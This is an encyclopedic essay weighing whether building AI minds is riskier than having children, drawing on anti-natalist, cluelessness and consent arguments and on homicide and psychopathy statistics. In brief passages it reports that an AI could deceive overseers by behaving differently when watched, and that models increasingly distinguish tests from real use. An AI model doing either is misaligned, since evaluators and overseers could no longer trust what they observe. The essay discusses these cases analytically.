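# Whether building artificial minds carries a special risk of producing catastrophically harmful agents

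## What does it mean to compare building minds with having children?

People have compared building artificial intelligence (AI) to having children for about as long as they have studied AI. Parents cannot know, when they conceive a child, whether that child will grow up to be a murderer or a tyrant. A few children do, but almost nobody thinks having children is wrong for that reason. People who build artificial minds also make something whose character they cannot fully foresee, yet many critics think that even a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough for them to stop. The comparison raises the question of whether makers of minds should have to meet a stricter standard than parents, and if so, why.

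*Silicon Children*, a personal essay that a writer named Mike wrote with help from the language model Claude, briefly compares building AI to having children. He writes that people try to raise their children well, and adds, "Some become psychopaths. We don't refuse to have children because of the risk." He thinks the makers of AI are in the same position and can only do their best. The full version of this reasoning is the parity argument, which holds that anyone who accepts the risks of having children must accept comparable risks in building artificial minds.

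The comparison goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He recognized that the machine's teacher will often know very little about what is going on inside it, and that learned processes never give a fully certain result. Both points also apply to a human pupil. But unlike a parent, Turing's experimenter can build one child machine, see how well it learns and then build another, and if he can trace a weakness to its cause he can change the design.

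Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the comparison its usual name in *Mind Children* (1988). He described the machines of his day as needing the "parental care and hovering attention of any newborn," but expected them to grow up and displace their parents, leaving a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny." He was evidently cheerful about this. Leithauser (1989), reviewing the book for *The New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA*, thought him open to the charge of neglecting the darker moral side of his vision. The economist Robin Hanson has since gone further, calling AIs our literal descendants in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, relays an account of a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would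 need to reproduce biologically.

Turing's child machine has a rough counterpart in how developers now train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. Developers begin with imitative learning, in which they train a neural network on an immense body of mostly human text. An algorithm adjusts the connections inside the network after each error, until the network produces roughly what a human would have written in the same place. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as working code, so that the model learns whatever behaviour earns the reward.

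### Danger without consciousness

An artificial mind is a built system that pursues goals and makes plans flexibly enough to count as an agent, whether or not it is conscious. A language model that answers one question and stops hardly fits this definition, but the same model fits much better once its makers connect it to tools and leave it to work through a long task with little supervision.

Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over society, or human extinction. This is broader than "existential risk," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophic harm even if civilisation fully recovered.

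A dangerous agent, in the sense used here, has both the disposition and the power to do catastrophic harm. A man who longs to kill millions but has only a kitchen knife is not one, though he is a danger to his neighbours. Neither is a head of state who has nuclear weapons but no wish to use them. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) similarly attributes the threat to a system with both the capability and the objective, "either directly or indirectly," to eradicate humanity. As "indirectly" implies, an agent can have a harmful disposition without hating anyone, if it pursues a goal that destroys people along the way and does not stop on their account.

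These definitions do not include consciousness, and an example from Moravec, quoted by Leithauser, helps show why. Moravec imagined a large robot with a detector that sends a "pain" signal whenever a human being is near. The signal interrupts whatever the robot is doing, so the robot becomes shy of people and less likely to injure them. Leithauser complained that Moravec soon drops the quotation marks and writes as though the signal were real pain. The complaint is fair as a point about what the robot feels, but it makes no difference to the safety of the people nearby. Whether or not the signal is felt as pain, this robot keeps its distance from people and one with the opposite wiring would approach them. Turing had already defined reward and punishment by their effects on later behaviour, and noted that his definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings.

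*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a system could also deceive its overseers without having any experiences, by detecting when people are watching it and behaving differently when they are not. VanRullen attributes the contrary belief, that a conscious AI would be a threat because it is conscious, to a common confusion between consciousness and intelligence.

Much of the ethical literature on artificial minds is nevertheless about conscious ones, because much of it is concerned with whether makers can wrong the minds they build. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) is typical in holding that consciousness dramatically raises the ethical stakes, since makers can wrong a being that can suffer. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky separate sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, from sapience, which includes self-awareness and responsiveness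 to reasons. They allow that an artificial mind might have sapience without sentience. It is hard to say whether such a mind could be wronged, but it could certainly do harm.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) dissents, arguing that AI would be safer if its makers could prove that it was not conscious. The worry is that an AI that believed itself conscious might conclude that it was a "utility monster" and that morality permitted it to kill all humans. A utility monster is an imaginary being that gains so much more welfare from every resource than anyone else does that maximising total welfare would require giving it everything. An AI could become harmful this way, but the danger would depend on what it believed about itself. An unconscious system could falsely believe that it was such a being, and a conscious one could reject the inference, so consciousness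 is at most one possible cause of danger among others. The paper concedes that people could still put a provably unconscious AI to very dangerous uses.

### Five quantities

Whether building minds is a worse gamble than having children depends on five quantities. People who disagree are often thinking of different ones.

- How many minds people make (N).
- The chance that any one of them has a disposition to do serious harm (p).
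- How much harm one such mind would do, given its power (H).
- Whether the failures are independent or happen together.
- The chance that somebody catches a harmful mind before it acts (c).

If one ignores detection for the moment, the expected harm, meaning the average over many imagined repetitions of the gamble, is

expected harm = N × p × H.

Suppose that people build a thousand minds and that each has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, so that p is 0.001. On average, one of the thousand will be harmful. If a harmful mind would kill ten people, the expected harm is ten deaths. If the minds were more powerful but no more wicked, and a harmful one would kill a million people, the expected harm would be a million deaths.

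A different calculation gives the chance that at least one mind turns out harmful. Each mind is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the minds are independent of one another, all N of them are harmless with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and so

chance of at least one harmful mind = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.001, the risk is 0.1% for one mind, about 9.5% for a hundred, 63% for a thousand, and above 99.99% for ten thousand. To keep the risk from a thousand minds to 1%, their makers would need to lower p to about one in a hundred thousand.

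The arithmetic that makes the 63% look like an argument against building minds also applies to births. If only one child in a million grew up with a murderous disposition, a hundred million births would almost certainly produce at least one such person. People live with that because one murderous person can usually kill only a few others before someone stops him. So a high chance of at least one bad case does not by itself separate artificial minds from children. It becomes alarming when a single bad case is enough for a catastrophe, which depends on H and c.

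Detecting harmful minds before they act lowers p. If nine in ten are caught, p falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the risk from a thousand minds falls from 63% to about 9.5%. Expected harm falls by a factor of ten. This assumes that each harmful mind is caught or missed independently of the others, but an inspection that misses a flaw in one system may miss the same flaw in all the others.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that minds turn out harmful independently of one another. Siblings have different genes and different lives, but copies of an AI model start out identical. In the extreme case where all thousand minds are exact copies and share one disposition, there is a 99.9% chance that none is harmful and a 0.1% chance that all of them are. The expected number of harmful minds is still one, but the chance of having any drops from 63% to 0.1%. When many systems fail together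 because they share a cause, this is called correlated failure. If a thousand harmful agents acting together can do more than a thousand times the harm of one, for instance because no unaffected systems remain to oppose them, then multiplying N by p by a fixed H understates the danger.

Real systems lie between these extremes. Copies of a model share their training, but they receive different inputs, and there is usually some randomness in their outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this variation for single queries. They sampled many answers to the same query and counted the share that showed a given bad behaviour, such as useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Many queries that a model almost always refused had a small chance of getting a harmful answer all the same. If the queries have chances p₁, p₂ and so on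 up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which reduces to the simpler formula when all the chances are equal. A bad answer is a much smaller thing than a harmful disposition, but the arithmetic of scale is the same.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky list several facts about human reproduction that need not hold for machines, and most of them alter one of the five quantities. Human parents have little influence over their child's character, while the maker of an AI may be able to shape its character, which could raise or lower p. A child takes fifteen to twenty years to mature, so other people have time to notice that something is wrong. A copied AI starts out mature and can begin copying itself at once, so the number of copies could double in minutes or hours if the hardware is available. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that many of the moral norms for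 human reproduction will need rethinking for machines. This is a reason not to draw quick inferences from children to AI, but it doesn't settle whether the risk from AI is higher or lower.

### Where the estimates come from

This arithmetic is of little use without a value for p. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of past cases, called the reference class. For example, an insurer who knows only a new driver's age starts from the accident rate among drivers of that age.

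The obvious reference class for a newborn child is everyone who has lived before, which provides an enormous record. An artificial mind has several possible reference classes, including human beings, the language models built so far and new technologies in general, and these may give different answers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it is a mistake to treat AIs as a species with fixed characteristics. Human beings share a common brain architecture, while the range of possible AI designs is presumably far wider than the range of human minds. They answer the question of whether AIs will be good or evil by asking, "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" A clean record for one AI design is therefore weaker evidence about the next design than a clean record for one generation of children is about their younger siblings.

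A base rate can also mislead when most of the harm lies in rare cases. If 999 out of a thousand harmful agents kill one person each and the last kills a million, the average is about a thousand deaths per agent. Someone who examined a hundred of them at random would have a 90% chance of missing the last one and would then report an average of one death. This is tail risk, the risk from rare outcomes so bad that they may account for most of the expected harm.

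Testers of AI systems face this problem. Jones and colleagues note that a typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions every day. They take the riskiest queries in a small test, measure how the highest risk grows as the test gets larger, and extend the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when one failure could be a catastrophe. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use, and that the model responds to both in the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release.

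## If having children is acceptable, must building artificial minds be acceptable too?

Estimates of the risk from artificial minds are so shaky that it is tempting to look for an argument that does without them. The parity argument seems to be one. Set out in steps, it is:

1. People who have a child expose others to some risk that the child will grow up to do serious harm, and they cannot rule this out beforehand.
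2. Having a child is usually permissible all the same.
3. People who build an artificial mind also expose others to some risk that it will do serious harm, and they cannot rule this out either.
4. If two acts both expose others to a risk of harm, and no morally relevant difference separates them, then either both are permissible or neither is.
5. No morally relevant difference separates having a child from building an artificial mind.
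6. So building an artificial mind is usually permissible.

It is hard to deny that both practices carry some risk, or that people should treat like cases alike. The argument therefore depends on whether having children is permissible and whether the two practices differ in a relevant way. A critic who says they do must name a difference that bears on whether it is right to impose the risk. It isn't enough that one mind runs on neurons and the other on silicon chips.

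The size of the risk is an obvious candidate for a morally relevant difference between having children and building artificial minds. It is ordinarily acceptable for a couple to have a child, but not if they know that the birth would set off a deadly plague, even though both births are "risky." So the parity argument covers at most those artificial minds that are about as dangerous as children, and identifying them still requires estimates of the risk.

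Philosophers have also started from objections to AI and asked what they imply about having children. In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) examined three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious and concluded that each, applied consistently, should lead its author to regard procreation as morally problematic at best. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to reject the argument against AI. Anti-natalists already think procreation is wrong, so they lack this reason, but Chomanski holds that even they can accept the creation of some possibly conscious AI.

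His result concerns only three arguments, so it may not apply to other objections to AI. An objection based on the suffering of the created mind probably applies to children too, because they also suffer. But children can't be copied, so an objection based on a million identical copies going wrong together doesn't apply to them.

### Anti-natalists can reject both

One way to resist the parity argument is to deny that having children is permissible. The South African philosopher David Benatar is best known for holding that coming into existence always harms the person who comes into existence. He has a second argument, which he calls misanthropic, about the harm that person does to everyone else. As Magnusson notes in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* (2022), this is a distinct type of argument because it does not depend on the interests of the child. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic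 Argument for Anti-natalism*, reasoned from what he called the dark side of human nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* gives the steps, which are roughly these:

1. We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and will probably go on doing so.
2. Human beings cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
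3. So we have a presumptive duty not to create new human beings.

A presumptive duty is one that good enough reasons can override. This one requires people not to create dangerous beings themselves, but it does not require them to kill such beings or to stop others from creating them. Benatar thinks the duty applies if a new member of the species is likely to cause significant harm, even if not every member is dangerous.

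Benatar defends the duty by imagining people who breed a species of animal as destructive as human beings. He expects that almost everyone would condemn them. These breeders are more like AI developers than like parents, since they set out to make a new kind of creature and had no need to. If the duty holds at all, it also holds for artificial minds, because it isn't limited to any particular species. In this sense Benatar accepts parity, and critics of AI can use his argument to condemn both having children and building artificial minds without contradicting themselves.

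But condemning the creation of artificial minds would require a second premise, that they too cause vast harm. We have a long record of the harm humans do, but only a forecast for a new kind of mind. Someone could accept everything Benatar claims about people and still expect artificial minds to be gentler. His reasoning would then count against having children but not against AI development. It might even support creating a peaceful artificial successor to humanity, an outcome Moravec would have liked.

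The harm Benatar has in mind also differs from the harm that worries most critics of AI. He cites genocides, but he also gives great weight to what ordinary people do to animals and the environment. He says that people slaughter over 63 billion land animals a year for food, and that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 in a lifetime. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance p that a new person will do this sort of harm is close to one, and the harm H is moderate. The fear about artificial minds usually involves a small p and an enormous H. So a reader who thinks animal deaths matter very little can set aside much of Benatar's case and still be just as worried about an AI catastrophe.

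The most natural reply to Benatar is that people also do a great deal of good, perhaps enough to override the duty not to have children. He answers that the good would have to outweigh the harm to animals and the environment as well as to other people. He also doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder. He refuses to count benefits to future generations, since those generations would not exist if people followed the duty. A more modest reply is that some children will do enough good to justify their creation. Benatar accepts this, but points out that prospective parents are badly placed to know whether theirs will.

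If we apply the same rules to AI, benefits to later artificial minds would not count in favour of creating the first ones. Benefits to people already alive would count, and developers mostly promise these.

The two cases also differ in who would have the duty to stop. One couple's decision about having children makes almost no difference to the total harm that humanity does. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, presents the duty to end procreation as a collective one, based on the view that human existence is bad overall for human beings because of a form of evil that it causes. For artificial minds the collective is much smaller. A few dozen executives and officials could decide whether anyone trains the largest models next year, while no comparable group could decide whether people have children.

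Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, applied an anti-natalist argument to AI. A superbeneficiary is a being whose interests count for more than a human's, for instance because it can feel far more pleasure. On some utilitarian views, people might have a duty to create as many such beings as possible. Conklin responded with other philosophers' argument that people should have fewer children because a growing population worsens climate change and so threatens human survival. Artificial minds would also need energy, produce toxic waste, and use up the rare earth metals they depend on. She concluded that people have an overriding duty not to create superbeneficiaries, though perhaps only for now.

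These machines do harm by existing in large numbers, much as Benatar's meat eaters do, even if none of them is hostile or misbehaves. Cleaner power and better recycling would therefore weaken Conklin's argument, though they would not address worries about dangerous dispositions. Conklin doubts that recycling could improve fast enough.

### What parents cannot know

Most people will not give up the view that having children is permissible, so they need to explain why the risk a child might pose to others does not make it wrong. A common answer is that parents cannot know how a child will turn out, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. If this were the whole explanation, it would seem to excuse AI developers too.

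Philosophers call this sort of ignorance cluelessness. In a 2000 paper, James Lenman imagined a bandit who spares a woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a page on utilitarianism.net, describes a similar case in which a doctor many centuries ago saves a pregnant woman who also turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The doctor's act was plainly kind, but it was also one of the causes of a catastrophe.

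Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare set out one branch of his reasoning. The Holocaust changed who was born afterwards, and therefore everything those people and their descendants will ever do. If consequentialism were true, it would be nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But it is not hard to tell, so consequentialism must be false. The notes mention as one possible response that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust. This matters for parents as well, because they do not supply the followers and opportunity that even the worst person usually needs to do harm on that scale.

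Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives a more precise account of when such ignorance matters. She starts with someone who pauses on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays or hurries other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, with different descendants. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives an extreme example in which arriving at a pub a millisecond later replaces a line of moral saints with a line of moral monsters.

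Greaves shows that all these remote effects probably will not cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit. The total will on average be about 80 units from zero, in either direction, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So the remote consequences of helping the old lady are almost certainly larger than the good of getting her across the road.

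They do cancel in expectation, however. Let D be the rise of an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. For any story in which helping leads to D, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping leads to D. The person at the kerb should therefore think that

probability of D if she helps − probability of D if she does not = 0,

and D contributes nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts. What remains is the foreseeable good of helping. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness and thinks that it is harmless.

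Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, a rule for giving equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted rule leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about a book's colour, the rule gives a chance of one half that it is red, since it is either red or not. If you list ten possible colours, the same rule gives one tenth. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted rule is false but thinks that some restricted version must be true, because the statistics of medical trials depend on one. The blog post *consequentialism and cluelessness* replies to Lenman more directly, arguing that saving a child has an expected value of one life and that our ignorance of the long-term effects gives no reason against it.

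Simple cluelessness excuses much of what parents do. A couple who conceive on Monday instead of Tuesday get a different child, and for all they know either one could become a tyrant. The two possibilities are symmetrical, so the couple need not worry about which day they choose. The decision whether to have a child at all lacks this symmetry, because only a child who exists can commit a murder. Greaves lists "whether or not to have children" among the harder cases, which she calls complex cluelessness.

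Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act will tend to be much better than those of another, and also reasons to think that they will tend to be much worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population is bad and serious arguments that it is good. Nobody can dismiss these arguments by matching each one with an exact opposite, because they are different arguments and rest on different evidence.

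Building an artificial mind can involve either kind of ignorance. Developers usually begin training a model from random numbers, and choosing between two sets of these numbers is much like the couple's choice between Monday and Tuesday. But deciding whether to build a powerful new kind of mind is a clear case of complex cluelessness, because the definite reasons to expect large benefits, such as faster medical research, are not symmetrical with the definite reasons to expect large harms, such as loss of human control.

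Developers can be uncertain about an effect without being clueless about it. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable whenever there is clear overall reason to think that one choice makes it more likely, even if it remains extremely unlikely. In an example of Hájek's, a psychopath considers setting up a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. Nobody can truthfully claim that billions of people would die if he did it, only that they might. Setting up the device would still be monstrous because it would create that chance. Likewise, a developer who believes that a system has a real chance of causing a catastrophe cannot plead ignorance just because the outcome is uncertain.

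The harder cases are those in which the developer doesn't know the chance either. Suppose, purely for illustration, that building a certain mind would save a million lives but might also kill a billion people. The expected number of lives saved is

1,000,000 − (chance of catastrophe × 1,000,000,000).

Building is better than not building if the chance is below one in a thousand, and worse if it is above. Suppose the evidence supports any figure between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. Building then has an expected gain of 900,000 lives at the low end and an expected loss of nine million at the high end. Greaves considers several rules. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate, so it permits both building and not building. A strict rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on any reasonable estimate, so it forbids both. She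 thinks the most promising view is that there is no definite answer about which act is permissible. She also takes seriously the sceptical reply that a rational person should settle on one estimate and act on it.

Greaves adds that people face complex cluelessness all the time, such as when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and that most learn to live with it. She thinks constant paralysis over such decisions borders on illness. This is probably part of why nobody expects prospective parents to calculate. But her everyday cases also include a government deciding whether to go to war, and people do expect a government to gather evidence and answer to others for its judgment. Building a powerful artificial mind looks more like that decision than like choosing a job.

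Burch-Brown (2014) argued in *Clues for Consequentialists* that although the remote effects of single acts are unknown, there is good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better than others. People have been having children for thousands of generations, so parents know roughly what children in general do when they grow up, even though they cannot foresee what their own child will do. Parents are therefore excused partly by their ignorance and partly because people know the practice well and have found its risks bearable.

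### Who imposes the risk, and who chooses the traits

Even if a birth and a new AI system carried equal risks, the risks of having children would be more mutual. Drivers endanger one another every day, and most accept this because they drive too. Similarly, a couple expose their neighbours to the risk that their child will become dangerous, the neighbours do the same to them, and every adult who might object was once a child who posed that risk. But a handful of firms build the most capable AI systems, and the danger from them falls on everyone, including people such as a farmer in Kenya who impose no comparable risk on those firms' staff.

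This is a real difference, but it concerns fairness more than danger. If every household could build a potentially catastrophic mind, the risk would be mutual, but everyone would be much worse off. Mutual exposure is also only part of why people accept the risks of others having children. Even those who never have any will depend on the next generation to grow their food and nurse them in old age. AI firms can also promise benefits to people who don't build artificial minds, but they cannot claim that everyone they endanger has chosen to build them too.

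Parents also have a stronger personal claim than AI developers to take the risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia on how deeply decisions about having children shape a person's life and identity. Training a model may matter a great deal to the engineers, but it is hard to believe it matters to a corporation in this way. Preventing births would also require a state to control people's bodies. Conklin mentions India's mass sterilisation programme of the 1970s and China's one-child policy, which critics have condemned as violations of human rights. Even Benatar, who thinks contraception is morally required, does not want the law to require it. Limiting AI training would involve inspecting data centres, which may be costly and intrusive, but far less intrusive than forced sterilisation. A government could therefore have good reason to restrict AI but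 not reproduction, even if the two were equally risky.

Reproduction may also be necessary in a way that building artificial minds is not. Magnusson draws on Samuel Scheffler's conjecture that the value of people's projects depends on a "collective afterlife," meaning that other people will live on after them. If so, the present generation might be justified in having at least as many children as this requires, despite the risk of catastrophic harm. Magnusson is discussing harm to the children, but the reasoning applies equally well to harm they might do to others. A world without births would lose almost everything that people hope to protect from dangerous adults. Building artificial minds would have the same justification only if humanity needed them to survive, or if people accepted them as descendants, as Hanson does but few others do so far.

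The remaining difference is that a designer chooses traits. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people who created a human-like AI would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible for its existence and much of its character. His argument is about duties to the AI, but if makers are responsible for its character, they plausibly also bear some responsibility for what that character leads it to do to others. A father usually isn't to blame for a shooting merely because he had the son who committed it, but he shares the blame if he trained his son to fight and gave him the gun.

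Developers, like Turing's teacher, cannot be certain what their training will produce, but they have far more influence over the result than parents do. Developers who use this influence well may produce minds that are safer than the average child, which would support the parity argument. Their influence also weakens the argument, because developers who could have made a system safer and did not bother have less of an excuse than parents, who never had the option.

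A parent's responsibility for a child's actions also fades as the child grows up. When a grown man commits a murder, people blame him and rarely his mother, because he could have chosen otherwise. It is unclear whether any artificial mind will become responsible for its actions in the same way. If nobody can sensibly punish a system or accept its apology, responsibility for what it does can only lie with the people who built or deployed it.

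### Would those at risk endorse it afterwards?

Lang defends treating the two practices differently, holding that creating sentient AI is impermissible while having children ordinarily is not. The argument concerns the risk to the AI itself and builds on Seana Shiffrin's argument against procreation, which philosophers usually explain with two stories. In the first, a man is trapped in a car that is about to explode, and you can free him only by breaking his arm. There is no time to ask him, but you may do it because he would agree if he could. In the second, a millionaire wants to give money to the people of a nearby island, who are already comfortably off and whom he cannot contact. He drops heavy cubes of gold from his jet, and one breaks a woman's arm. She is now a million dollars richer, yet he seems to have had no right to do it. The rescuer prevented a greater harm, while the millionaire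 caused harm to provide a benefit that nobody needed.

Having a child seems to resemble dropping the gold, since a child who never existed would not have missed anything. DeGrazia replies that parents often impose hardships on their children for pure benefits, for example when they push them to excel at music or sport. Lang also thinks that Shiffrin's argument fails for procreation, but because parents can reasonably expect their child to later endorse having been created, without being deluded. The condition about delusion matters because Benatar maintains that people are glad to be alive largely through a natural bias towards optimism. Lang thinks that makers of sentient AI cannot reasonably expect such an endorsement, so Shiffrin's argument succeeds against them. However, *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* (*Philosophia*, 2026) defends the consent argument as a serious challenge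 to ordinary procreation too.

Lang's reasoning might also apply to danger to other people if we ask whether the people put at risk, rather than the created mind, could be expected to endorse its creation. For children, the answer is fairly clearly yes. Nearly everyone knows that some babies grow up to be murderers, but hardly anyone wishes that other people would stop having babies. This attitude rests on long experience with other people's children. Nobody has comparable experience with powerful artificial minds, so a developer who predicts that the public will be grateful is guessing. To this extent, Lang's difference between children and artificial minds also applies to danger to others, and it counts against the parity argument.

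The comparison with having children is imperfect, though, because the public can consent before an artificial mind is built, whereas a child cannot consent before she exists. The millionaire's victims were already living on their island, and he dropped the gold without asking only because he had no way to reach them. An AI company can ask the public, or at least submit to laws made by the public's representatives, so expecting people to be grateful later is a poor substitute for seeking their permission.

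Danger to others also raises a problem about who does the endorsing. The child in Lang's argument receives both the harms and the benefits of her life, so she is well placed to judge whether the benefits were worth the harms. A dangerous artificial mind may benefit some people and kill others. The survivors might be very glad that it was built, but they can't endorse it on behalf of the dead, and if humans went extinct, no people would be left to endorse it.

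The anti-natalist philosopher Gerald Harrison doubts that people's later gladness settles the matter, even for them. He argues that someone who places a large bet in your name without your consent has wronged you even if the bet wins. He uses this to argue against having children, and Lang would have to resist the argument in that case. It applies more literally to building artificial minds, because the people whose lives are at stake already exist and have something to lose.

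## How often do human beings turn out to be catastrophically dangerous?

People accept the risk that other people's children pose partly because they have lived with it for so long. To compare it with the risk from artificial minds, it helps to estimate how many people have ever been born. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the total at about 117 billion up to 2022. The Bureau's demographers began with two people in 190,000 BCE, took rough population figures for a dozen later dates, and assumed steady growth in between. They then applied a birth rate to each period, such as 80 births a year for every 1,000 people until 1 CE. They had no demographic data for more than 99% of this time, and think their total is, if anything, too low. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls it far too small, and Random Lives' *How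 many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports failing to reproduce the method. An error of a factor of two would make little difference to what follows.

The great majority of these people never killed anyone. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) defines intentional homicide as an unlawful killing by someone who meant to cause death or serious injury. It counts deaths in war separately, though the two are often hard to tell apart. Its *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) estimates 458,000 victims in 2021, using national statistics and, for countries without data, a model. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015.

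These are counts of victims, but we can use them to make a rough estimate of the number of killers. If the 2024 rate held throughout a life of 70 years, and each victim had a different killer, about 360 people in every 100,000, or one in 280, would kill somebody. The true share could be lower, because some people kill more than once, or higher, because several people sometimes commit a murder together. The same calculation gives about one in 75 for Latin America and the Caribbean, where the rate is 19.3, and one in 1,600 for Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where it is 0.9. Newborns in the two regions can hardly differ that much in character, so even the base rate for ordinary murder depends heavily on the gangs, guns and courts where a child grows up.

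Character matters too, and psychopathy is probably the trait most people would look for in a future murderer. It is a personality disorder whose usual signs include a lack of empathy and remorse. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults, excluding prisoners and patients. They estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, but the rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

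Part of this spread comes from the choice of test. Researchers generally regard the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised as the best one. A clinician uses an interview and case files to score a person on 20 items, and the usual threshold is 30 points out of 40. Studies using the checklist or one of its versions gave a combined rate of 1.2%, while those using other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4%. Both figures are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0 to 3.7% and 1.9 to 9.5%. A later study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), applied six definitions to the same 682 people and found low rates on all of them.

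None of these percentages is the share of people who are dangerous. The 2021 review cites a meta-analysis in which 27.8% of homicide offenders reached the checklist's threshold, so most killers fell below it. Most psychopaths probably never kill anyone either. If one person in 280 kills, 27.8% of killers are psychopaths and 1.2% of the population are, then about 8% of psychopaths kill somebody. This calculation mixes figures from different countries and relies on a shaky 1.2%, so it shows little more than that being a psychopath is different from being a killer.

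A small minority commits most violent crime. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) used national registers to follow 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. Swedish courts convicted 93,642 of them, or 3.9%, of at least one violent crime between 1973 and 2004. People with three or more convictions made up 1.0% of the whole group and accounted for 63.2% of the violent-crime convictions. Those with eleven or more made up 0.1% of the group and accounted for about a fifth of the convictions. The figures leave out sexual offences, first-generation immigrants and every crime that did not end in a conviction, and Falk and colleagues warn that the concentration could be weaker in more violent countries.

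They also found that 44% of people with one violent conviction went on to get a second, 59% of those with two got a third, and 68% of those with three got a fourth. So police and courts can often identify the worst offenders by their records. Waiting for this evidence is acceptable only because each offence harms a few people at most. Criminal records would not help stop someone whose first serious crime killed a million people.

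### The few who did the most harm

The most frequent offender in the Swedish registers had 80 violent convictions, but even he could attack only a few people at a time. The largest killings in history depended on armies, secret police and obedient officials, and the people who did most to cause them gave the orders.

Deaths from private violence are also much steadier from year to year than deaths from war. UNODC reports that the annual number of homicides stayed between about 400,000 and 450,000 for two decades before the rise in 2021. Deaths in armed conflict averaged 94,000 a year from 2019 to 2021, then nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. Someone who looked only at 2019 to 2021 would conclude that murder is almost five times as deadly as war, and would miss the tail risk of a world war.

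A few rulers are at the far end of the tail. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, discuss Hitler, Stalin and Mao, each of whom was responsible for millions of deaths. They think all three showed strong "dark" traits, psychologists' term for narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends). Stalin, for example, turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torture. If a ruler causes five million deaths, all the world's murderers would take more than eleven years to kill as many, at the recent average of 440,000 homicides a year.

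Althaus and Baumann are cautious about how much of this to blame on personality. Historians and journalists may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused disasters than in leaders who did well. Political instability or an extreme ideology might also explain the atrocities better than anyone's character. Still, they think a leader's personality can make a substantial difference, at least in an autocracy, because some people who rose to power within fairly autocratic regimes governed much better. One of their examples is Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the same party and state as Stalin, and also had thousands of nuclear weapons, but killed far fewer people. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet institutions had changed a good deal in the thirty years between them, but it does show that a leader can hold enormous power without causing enormous harm.

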